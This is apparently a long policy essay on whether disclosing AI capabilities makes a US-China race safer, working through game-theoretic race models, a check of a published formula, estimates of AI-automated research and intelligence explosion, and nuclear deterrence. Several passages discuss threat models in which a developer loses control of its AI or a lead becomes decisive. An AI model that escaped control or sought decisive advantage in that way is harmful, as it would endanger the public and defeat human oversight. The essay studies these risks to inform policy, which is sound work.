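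Lawmakers and technology companies called for stronger controls on chip exports, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, asked the national security adviser to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip they said DeepSeek had used extensively. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) objected that existing controls were making Chinese companies more competitive.

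It is harder to show that R1 changed what the government did. Trump had ordered a review of export controls on 20 January, before the alarm over DeepSeek, so even a later restriction on the H20 would be hard to attribute to R1 alone. He had also announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure days before the stock market fell. The White House said the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek but, Reuters noted, did not say whether any action would follow. The early reaction concerned chips, markets and competition, so it does not show whether any American company spent less time on safety.

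The R1 release was a poor disclosure in one respect, because nobody had verified DeepSeek's account of its costs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* describes a dispute over how to read the release. Some people called it a "Sputnik moment", while others thought this an overreaction because the company might have used more computing power and money than it admitted. If the sceptics were right, some of the alarm came from a misleading claim that an inspection might have corrected.

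### Why secrecy may be no safer

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a government that stays silent can seldom keep its rival ignorant for ever, and the rival may find out at a worse moment. The superpowers discovered South Africa's nuclear test site when it was nearly ready for use, and they could respond calmly because the bomb was no great threat to either of them. If American officials discovered that China was about to finish a model far ahead of their own, they would have little time for talks and more reason to consider a preventive attack.

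Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers. Advance notice might have reduced the shock, but an agreement like Daley's, which covers only training runs above a threshold, could have missed R1. DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models.

Secrecy also leaves governments to guess, as the Americans did during the missile gap. AI Frontiers warns that a wrong guess could lead to sabotage, for example if China stockpiled chips for a cloud computing service and Washington mistook this for a surge towards superhuman AI. Even Armstrong and colleagues, who make the case for ignorance, add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals need to reach any agreement.

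Another reply is that Sputnik and R1 are weak evidence about negotiated disclosure. In each case, one side chose when to demonstrate a success in public. South Africa planned to use disclosure in a similar way. Under a strategy its leaders approved in 1978, it would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If seriously threatened, it would privately tell the United States or other powers in the hope that they would intervene, and if that failed it might carry out a nuclear test. States that reveal capabilities to frighten or impress others can expect a strong reaction.

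A negotiated agreement would require both sides to report regularly, even when their results were disappointing. Governments could receive these reports in private, without a stock market crash or a president publicly promising to win the race, so they would have more time to think and less need to look tough.

But a calm, confidential report will not remove the temptation to skip tests if it shows both governments that they are almost level. Whether they give in depends partly on how likely a small advantage is to win the race.

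## The case that the effect depends on how decisive the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. They argue that rivals who learn they are level will abandon their precautions only if a slightly better performance is likely to win. Where luck matters more, they think disclosure makes the race safer, because states that are far apart learn they need not compete so hard.

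Decisiveness is their term for how likely a small lead is to win the race. If they are right, supporters and critics of disclosure may be describing different kinds of race. Much of their reasoning holds up, but their comparison of openness and secrecy relies on a formula that seems to be wrong.

### How the model works

The basic set-up comes from Armstrong and colleagues, with two states as the competitors. Each has a capability, *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Capability stands for what a state brings to the race, such as its wealth and military spending. Each state chooses a level of safety, *s*, and its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*.

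Better performance makes winning more likely. State 1 wins with probability

e<sup>*m*·*k*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*m*·*k*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*m*·*k*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

where e is the constant 2.718 and *m* is decisiveness. Suppose state 1 performs better by 0.1. If *m* is 0, that lead is useless and each state has an even chance. State 1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, state 1 becomes certain to win, and the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

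Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search through many ideas without knowing which will work. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow down neutrons, but Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already discovered that graphite would work and failed to apply the discovery. Decisiveness is high when a technology improves on an existing one and everybody knows how to turn resources into progress.

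As before, the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works instead of causing a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity. State 1's expected payoff is therefore

*s*<sub>1</sub> × (chance that 1 wins) + (1 − η) × *s*<sub>2</sub> × (chance that 2 wins)

If η is 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, which is not much better than a disaster.

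Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: public information, where both states know both capabilities; private information, where each state knows only its own; and no information, where neither state knows even its own. In each case they look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

### If the better performer always wins

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see without luck. Suppose that η is 0.9 and that the leader has a capability of 1.

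Under private information the leader takes the same precautions whoever its rival is. Suppose that every state sets its safety at some fixed share, *a*, of its capability. A state that gives up a sliver of safety can then beat some rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. Performance rises by 1 − *a* for each extra point of capability, so a sliver of size *d* brings rivals up to *d*/(1 − *a*) more capable within reach. They make up a fraction *d*/(μ(1 − *a*)) of all possible rivals. Beating one of them instead of losing to it is worth η*s*, or η*ax*. Against this, the state runs an extra risk of *d* in all the races it would have won anyway, which are a fraction *x*/μ of the total. The gain and the loss are equal when

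η*a*/(1 − *a*) = 1, so *a* = 1/(1 + η)

The leader's safety is therefore 1/1.9, or 0.53, and the chance of a disaster is 47 per cent.

Under public information the leader's safety depends on the gap. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the gap. Winning that way is worth about *s* minus the gap to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The two states stop undercutting each other when these are equal, which happens when

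*s* = gap/η, up to a maximum of 1

If the rival's capability is 0.91, the gap is 0.09 and the leader's safety is only 0.1, so disclosure raises the chance of a disaster from 47 to 90 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.1, the gap is 0.9 and the leader takes every precaution, so the chance falls to zero. For this leader, disclosure reduces the risk only if the gap is larger than about 0.47.

Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often states turn out to be close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams give these average risks in a race without luck:

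- private information: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) if μ is below 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if it is higher
- public information: η/μ − η²/(3μ²), provided that μ is at least η

With η at 0.9 and μ at 1, the average risk is 63 per cent under public information and 65 per cent under private information. If μ rises to 3, the average risk falls to 27 per cent under public information and 13 per cent under private information. These averages appear in neither paper and were calculated from the formulas.

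A larger μ means capability counts for more relative to cutting corners. This makes both kinds of race safer, but it helps the secret race more. A secret race is dangerous when both states are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ, whereas an open race is dangerous when the states are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to μ.

When η is 0.9, the average risk is the same with public and private information at a μ of about 1.44, and above that disclosure is more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a formula that puts this turning point at 2.84, but that cannot be right, because at μ = 2 the risk is already higher with public information (38 per cent) than with private information (30 per cent).

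### What luck changes

If two states are exactly level and know it, giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 for each unit of safety given up. The extra chance is worth η*s* to the state. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the half of races that it would have won anyway. So it stops cutting when

η*s* × *m*/4 = 1/2, or *s* = 2/(*m*η)

With η at 0.9, level rivals take every precaution as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.56 when *m* is 4 and to 0.22 when it is 10. This supports the main intuition of Emery-Xu and colleagues that even bitter enemies who know they are level have little reason to risk disaster if doing so barely improves their odds of winning.

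Luck does not make every open race safer, though. The table gives the chance of a disaster under public information for the leader in the earlier example, calculated from the model's equations with η at 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Rival's capability is 0.91 | Rival's capability is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 10% |
| 6 | 62% | 17% |
| 20 | 87% | 14% |
| No luck at all | 90% | 0% |

Luck makes the race much safer when the rival is close, because both states restore their precautions, but some luck is more dangerous than none when the rival is far behind. At *m* = 3 the leader takes every precaution, but the laggard takes only about half of them and wins 22 per cent of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how, as decisiveness falls, careless laggards win more often, which adds to the risk, but cutting corners also gives less of an advantage, so states do less of it.

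Risk under public information generally rises with decisiveness, but they report that it dips slightly once *m* passes 20. The second column also helps explain this dip, since by then a laggard that is far behind has almost no chance of a lucky win.

### The published switch at *m* = 6

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the average risk for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. When *m* is close to 0, states take every precaution and the race is safe with or without disclosure. As *m* rises, private information is the most dangerous of the three situations until about *m* = 6, above which public information is the most dangerous. So they conclude that governments should reveal capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and keep them private near the end.

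Having no information is again the safest of the three cases. A state that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it, and it knows that its rival is in the same position. Even without luck, the average risk is 20 per cent when states have no information, compared with about 49 per cent in the other two cases.

They explain the crossing by how quickly states restore their precautions as luck becomes more important. Under public information, a small change in performance between close rivals has a large effect on who wins. A fall in decisiveness reduces that effect, so they soon become more careful. Under private information, a state cannot tell that its rival is close. A strong state expects to be well ahead, and its chance of winning changes little when decisiveness first falls, so it has less reason to change its behaviour. A weak state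 never learns that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks.

In their plot, disclosure is more dangerous above *m* = 6, but this gap must close as *m* grows and luck matters less, because the plot uses the value of μ at which open and secret races are equally dangerous without luck. With a larger μ, disclosure would remain more dangerous in the limit.

The summary on the Effective Altruism Forum offers some evidence that real races are not very decisive. Leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, which would be surprising if a tiny lead settled the race. This is fair evidence against the most extreme version of the model, but the laboratories may also have acted this way because they were not bitter enemies, or because some of their safety work improved their products.

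### A problem with the switch

The switch depends on the curve for private information, and the formula behind that curve has a simple test. If every state has the same capability, each state knows its rival's capability whether or not anyone discloses it, so public and private information should lead to the same level of safety.

If η is 1, level rivals with public information choose a safety level of 2/*m*, and the formula for no information gives the same answer. The private-information formula gives 2 ln 2/*m*, or about 1.39/*m*, even though the race is really the same. For *m* = 4, that means a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.5.

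The mistake probably arises because the formula adds luck to a rival's capability and then assumes that the rival chooses its precautions to suit the total, as if it knew in advance how lucky it would be. In the model as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, states choose their precautions before they know who will be lucky. The mistake disappears when there is no luck, so it does not affect the averages for that case.

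Solving the private-information case numerically changes the comparison at moderate levels of decisiveness. With the values in the paper's plot and *m* = 4, the published formula gives an average risk of 36 per cent under private information, compared with 31 per cent under public information. That agrees with the paper's claim that openness is safer below *m* = 6. But the numerical solution, found by applying the rule for who wins and finding the point where no state wants to change its precautions, gives a risk of only about 23 per cent under private information. At *m* = 3, the risk is about 13 per cent under private information and 18 per cent under public information. Secrecy is therefore safer at both levels, where the paper recommends openness.

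These figures warrant some caution because they come from a check of the published equations, not a published correction, and cover only one combination of μ and η. But the test with identical states uses only the formulas in the paper, and it is hard to see how the private-information formula could be correct given the result.

A weaker claim about decisiveness still holds. Disclosure does little harm when luck largely decides the race, because even evenly matched rivals then take nearly all their precautions. But disclosure does not necessarily make such a race safer than secrecy would, because luck also makes states more careful in a secret race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

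### Enmity

The case for openness is stronger when states are less hostile. In a race without luck in which μ is 1, disclosure lowers the average risk only from 65 to 63 per cent when η is 0.9, but from 56 to 42 per cent when η is 0.5. Openness can therefore be clearly safer even in the most decisive race possible, if losing to the other side is tolerable.

Enmity (η) matters so much because a laggard has to decide whether overtaking the leader is worth a greater risk of disaster. If the leader's safe success would give the laggard half the value of winning, the laggard gives up sooner, and the leader can keep more of its precautions. With a gap of 0.09, the leader's safety is 0.1 when η is 0.9, 0.18 when η is 0.5, and 0.45 when η is 0.2.

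Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would be dangerous whoever won. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to build a slightly better fighter jet or tank, because coming second would do them little harm.

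For AI, this means that enmity may rise as the technology becomes more powerful, even if relations between Washington and Beijing do not worsen. In this model, decisiveness is how surely a small lead wins the race. How long the winner's advantage lasts and what the winner could do with it are part of enmity, because they affect how much a state loses by coming second.

Decisiveness and enmity each make the other more dangerous. For level rivals, safety is 2/(*m*η), so it depends only on the product of decisiveness (*m*) and enmity (η). A state with an enmity of 0.2 takes every precaution until *m* reaches 10, whereas one with an enmity of 0.9 starts cutting precautions at 2.2. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues with public information, highly decisive races become as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low.

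Governments may be able to do more about enmity than about decisiveness, which depends largely on the technology. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. A promise that the winner would share the benefits of advanced AI would have a similar effect in the model if the loser believed it. Such a promise might improve safety more than exchanging information would, and might also make that exchange less dangerous.

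### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. That describes AI poorly, since a laggard could also lose control of its own system or cause an accident while trying to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from 1, as in the basic model, down to 0.5, where the loser's safety counts equally.

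The risk of disaster rises as the loser's share grows. A state that takes precautions bears all of the resulting loss in performance, but now gets only part of the benefit if it wins, because its rival's carelessness could still cause a disaster. It therefore has a reason to leave precautions to its rival, just as countries have a reason to leave cuts in carbon emissions to others.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when states have no information. The old safety level is then multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), which is 0.55 when η is 0.9 and both states count equally. In the race without luck where μ is 1.44, this lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the chance of a disaster from 20 to 56 per cent. In the simulations for public information, at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, risk also rises as the loser's share grows.

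A partial offset is that weak states have more reason to be careful if their precautions matter even when they lose, at least if they would benefit from a rival's safe success. In the private-information results, the most dangerous states are then fairly strong ones, which are also likely to win. The exact formula for this case builds on the doubtful one for private information, so the argument for expecting the effect is more convincing than the estimate of its size.

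In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, governments should give more attention to highly capable developers and encourage them not to shirk, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This would be an unusual disclosure agreement, because safety information would flow to the state that is already ahead. A laggard would have a selfish reason to accept it, because the leader's accidents would harm it too. But if the safety knowledge also improved performance, the laggard would be helping its rival to win.

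### Democracies and autocracies

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies may mind more, because they tend to take greater care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when the competitors mind a disaster more on average.

A careless state also makes its rival less careful. If an autocracy cuts its precautions, its performance improves, so a democracy racing against it is more likely to lose. Losing also becomes worse for the democracy, because the autocracy's technology is more likely to cause a disaster. Both changes give the democracy a reason to cut its own precautions below the level it would choose against another democracy.

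That logic does not depend on the type of government. The link to democracy is an assumption, and care over soldiers' lives is weak evidence about how a government would handle an AI accident. The more useful lesson for a disclosure agreement may be that states respond to how careful they think their rivals are. An American government that believes Chinese laboratories skip safety tests has a reason to let its own laboratories skip them. That reason would weaken if China could show that its laboratories were careful, even if it disclosed nothing about who was ahead.

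### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify four episodes by whether the gap between the rivals was large or small and whether the rivals knew which. The episodes include the space race, the missile gap and South Africa's secret bomb.

The remaining case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Everybody knows that countries without the bomb are far behind those that have it, and the paper argues that this gap makes a race look futile. Even countries with the technical ability to build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, have not done so, but North Korea's enmity was high enough that it built one anyway.

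The researchers picked the four cases to fit four categories, so the cases can illustrate the model but cannot test it. The treaty offers countries technology in return for restraint, and those that break it risk punishment, so their restraint may have little to do with knowing how far behind they are. The missile gap arose partly from Soviet boasting, which the model leaves out because its states either know a rival's capability or guess it from the correct range of possibilities.

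The table doesn't measure decisiveness either, so Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as a case study. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long its bombs would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and therefore less safe.

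However, certainty that a bomb will work is not quite the same as decisiveness. American officials could have been sure of finishing by 1945 without knowing whether a one-month lead over Germany would matter. A government might also spend more on a project just because it has become more likely to succeed. So the history fits this account, but it also fits several others.

### What the model leaves out

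The model leaves out war, which is its main omission for anyone designing an agreement between rival states. In the example of a leader at 1 and a rival at 0.1, disclosure removed all the danger in a race without luck, because the laggard accepted that it would lose. A real government that learned it was that far behind might consider a preventive attack, and the model cannot account for that risk of disclosure.

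The model also assumes that capabilities are fixed. A state can change its precautions after learning where it stands, but it can't buy more chips, hire more researchers or drop out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets greatly. A laggard learns only its rival's capability from disclosure, so the model ignores the danger of leaked techniques.

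The modelled race has one round and two competing states, so neither can reward the other for being careful or punish it for cheating. The researchers suggest studying repeated dealings in which agreements are possible, because each state could then base its restraint on what it saw the other doing. Making this possible may be the most important use of a disclosure agreement, but it cannot be studied in a one-round model.

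Nobody in the model decides whether to disclose. Nature or the researchers set the rules, and under public information both states learn the exact truth at no cost. The agreements that governments might sign would reveal only part of the truth. If a state declared a large training run under Daley's proposal, for instance, its rival would learn something about its capability but would still have to guess at much of it.

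Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that states know what safety research will achieve and that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, as they acknowledge in an August 2023 version of the paper. A cautious state that was unsure whether its safety research would work might do less of it, which would make the race more dangerous.

In the model, both states also know how decisive the race is and agree about it. In practice, governments would have to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that does not consider the race decisive may still cut corners if it thinks its rival does, because it expects the rival to cut corners first. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk if governments believe it. Exchanging capability figures would not settle a disagreement about how decisive the race is, because two governments could know exactly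 how good each other's models were and still disagree about whether a three-month lead was worth a serious risk of disaster.

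## Whether growing capability makes the race more decisive

People who call the AI race decisive may mean that a small lead in performance is enough to win, that the winner will stay ahead for good, or that coming second would be a disaster. These do not always go together. The Soviet Union beat the United States into orbit, but its lead lasted four months, and coming second did the United States little harm beyond embarrassment. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was also temporary, lasting four years.

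In the formal model, decisiveness (*m*) measures only how reliably a small lead wins, and the length of the winner's lead is part of enmity (η). A government might still consider that length separately, since it could tolerate being behind for a year but refuse to risk permanent defeat.

As AI improves, all of these could change, and so could the gap between the rivals.

| | How growing capability might change it | What this does to the effect of disclosure |
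|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness (*m*) | Rises if computing power reliably buys progress; stays low if progress depends on rare breakthroughs | When it rises, rivals who learn that they are level give up more precautions |
| How long the winner stays ahead | Lengthens if the winner's AI improves faster than rivals can copy it | When it lengthens, news that a rival is about to win becomes more alarming |
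| Enmity (η) | Rises if the winner could overpower the loser; rises less if nuclear deterrence survives | When it rises, close rivals take more risks, and a laggard has more reason to attack |
| Gap between rivals | Widens if a lead feeds on itself; narrows if techniques spread | A wide gap lets the leader be careful but alarms the laggard; a narrow gap does the reverse |

Some of these changes could cancel out. In a race without luck, the leader's safety is the gap divided by η. If growing capability doubled the gap from 0.09 to 0.18 but also raised η from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.18 to 0.20.

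### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect small leads to become large ones is that AI may soon do much of the research that improves AI. A developer with slightly better AI would then have slightly better researchers, and they would widen its lead.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a developer can use a better algorithm in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to make. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at the running costs of today's AI, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions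 of them, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

Adding researchers speeds up progress only briefly if ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each round of improvement therefore comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, while progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months.

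Suppose China were seven weeks behind the United States at that point. Seven weeks of progress would be worth 70 weeks today, so the American lead in capability would have become enormous. But if China could follow the same path, it would reach the same level seven weeks later. The lead in time need not grow, and a lot would depend on what the United States could do in those seven weeks. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to act first.

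Other constraints may well limit this cycle. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would slow the cycle even if AI did all the thinking. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments must grow this way, and they call the evidence on computing power mixed.

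There is better evidence that companies are handing research tasks to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give the starting figure as 1 per cent in March.

This is a striking rise over six months, but Anthropic produced the index and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If Claude did a quarter of the tasks but people still had to do the slow ones, research might speed up only a little. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

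### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

Their answer depends on three quantities, whose product must be more than 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort grows when AI capability rises. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that scale, they put the first quantity at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, so the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

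To see how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is an increase of about 9 per cent per point. An increase of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

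So the feedback seems too weak to sustain itself. The true figure may be lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and because research needs more than engineers' time. The survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points don't match it exactly.

But Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and they believe the effect of each extra point has been growing. The threshold is uncertain too. If the efficiency with which research improves algorithms is 1.9, the top of Chan and colleagues' range, instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15 to about 8 per cent, which is below 9. The two papers may not measure research effort in quite the same way, so this does not show that an explosion has begun, but it does show that a change within that range could change the answer.

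Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. They doubt that AI will be as good at making the breakthroughs that open up new approaches. If they are right, luck will still matter in the search for breakthroughs, and decisiveness may rise less than the speed of progress suggests. They also warn that acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between companies or countries, though they have no past case to test this on.

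### How long leads last

So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. If a small lead usually disappears within two months, a developer has little reason to think that skipping one more test will win the race.

These leads are between companies, however. The United States could stay ahead of China for years while American companies overtook one another every few weeks. A ranking of models may also miss the best ones, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it.

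The progress of open models, which anyone can download, may be a better guide to the gap between countries. In a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues, Edwards and Emberson found that open models were four months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish open models. If the best open models are Chinese, China is at most about four months behind by this measure, although the United States may have stronger unreleased models.

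Spying could shorten leads further. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage brief. A state that stole a finished model and had enough chips to run it would catch up immediately. But if progress became ten times faster, that state would soon fall behind again, because a five-week-old copy would be about as outdated as a year-old copy is today.

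People usually cite the spread of techniques as a reason to doubt that a race would be decisive, and it does make a permanent monopoly less likely. It therefore lowers enmity, since coming second matters less to a state that can soon catch up. But it also keeps rivals close, and in the formal model rivals give up their precautions when they are close. A race in which nobody can get far ahead could still be dangerous if both governments believed the next seven-week lead would be the last one that mattered.

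### What a winner could do to a nuclear power

Even if one state got far ahead, its rival might still be able to protect itself with nuclear weapons. James Fearon makes this argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), his essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against an American invasion. Similarly, Fearon argues that a country that became vastly richer through AI, or filled the battlefield with AI-controlled drones, still could not safely invade a nuclear power. It would also struggle to force concessions on anything the other side considered vital.

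AI could change this only by making it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A first strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. Suppose a country has 100 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. The defender can raise that chance by using decoys.

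Fearon thinks defence is harder still. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into a city or carried by underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, rivals lose their strongest reason to fear coming second, which lowers enmity even if a small lead still wins the race. The effect could be large. In the formal model, rivals who know they are evenly matched choose a safety level of 0.56 when *m* is 4 and η is 0.9. If secure nuclear forces reduced η to 0.5, they would take every precaution.

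His argument has limits, several of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks this fanciful. States that feared for their nuclear forces might protect them in dangerous ways, such as by hiding weapons in an enemy's country. Nuclear weapons are also less useful for defending territory that matters less to their owner, so an early lead in AI could still help a state seize such territory. China could keep its nuclear weapons and still lose influence over Taiwan or fall far behind economically.

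Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at imagining what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at imagining how humans might defeat them. A danger that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to help governments decide how worried to be. Fearon objects that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would protect anyone.

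Like Mueller, they warn that a mistaken fear of a first strike could lead to an attack, especially in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but does not rule out this sort of panic.

A short lead may be most likely to matter in cyberattacks. A new drone needs factories, supplies and soldiers who know how to use it, and seven weeks is too short to provide them. An AI that is better at breaking into computers can be used at once. Fearon accepts that a state whose AI could protect its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

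Disclosure agreements also look more promising if nuclear deterrence survives. Daley points out that some nuclear arms control agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. He worries that an AI race would offer no similar reason for restraint if it might end in a lasting monopoly. But if Fearon is right, the United States and China would remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons whoever won the AI race.

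### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

American officials often talk as if winning were all that mattered. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else.

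A president could talk about winning the AI race and mean only selling more AI products than China, without expecting anything like an intelligence explosion. American policy has also been less consistent than the slogans. The government allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which officials would have been unlikely to agree to if they thought a few months' lead would settle the balance of power. The tighter chip controls of November 2026 suggest more concern about China's progress, though a government might also tighten controls to gain something in negotiations.

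Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they see no public sign in China's words or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is in such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit if the government believes China is racing.

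This evidence makes it reasonable to doubt that China is racing, but it isn't conclusive. A government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. China could also compete hard over chips, robots and commercial AI without having a view on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against a race, acknowledge some evidence on the other side, including an October 2025 NBC News report that superintelligence was becoming a topic of discussion in China.

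Chinese officials' actions are also ambiguous. Their delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question at the 2024 talks in Switzerland, which suggests that they did not then expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. The alarm in Beijing over Mythos in the spring of 2026 may mean that some officials had started to take the possibility more seriously, but they could equally have been worried about the security of Chinese computers.

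Washington probably describes the race as more decisive than Beijing does, and neither consistently acts as if a small lead would settle it. That difference may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one, and a state in the formal model may cut its precautions merely because it expects its rival to do the same.

### Signs that expectations are changing

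Disclosure could change what governments believe about the race. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. They also want countries to develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. A rival would learn from such reports who was ahead and something about how much being ahead was worth.

Disclosing how much AI speeds up research could calm both governments or alarm them. If American companies reported that Claude and similar systems did half of their research but progress had barely sped up, Chinese officials would have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough. If the companies instead reported that each new model made research 20 per cent more productive for every point it gained on Epoch's index, the figure would be above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Officials in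 Beijing who had never taken an intelligence explosion seriously might then decide that they were in a race.

Some forecasters already expect an intelligence explosion soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Governments may not share this expectation, and their speeches are a poor guide to whether they do.

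Costly actions would be more informative. The United States, for example, could set up the crash programme that the commission recommended in 2024. It could also stop all sales of advanced chips to China and keep the ban in place through trade talks, despite the lost revenue. China's government could order competing companies to pool their chips for a single project.

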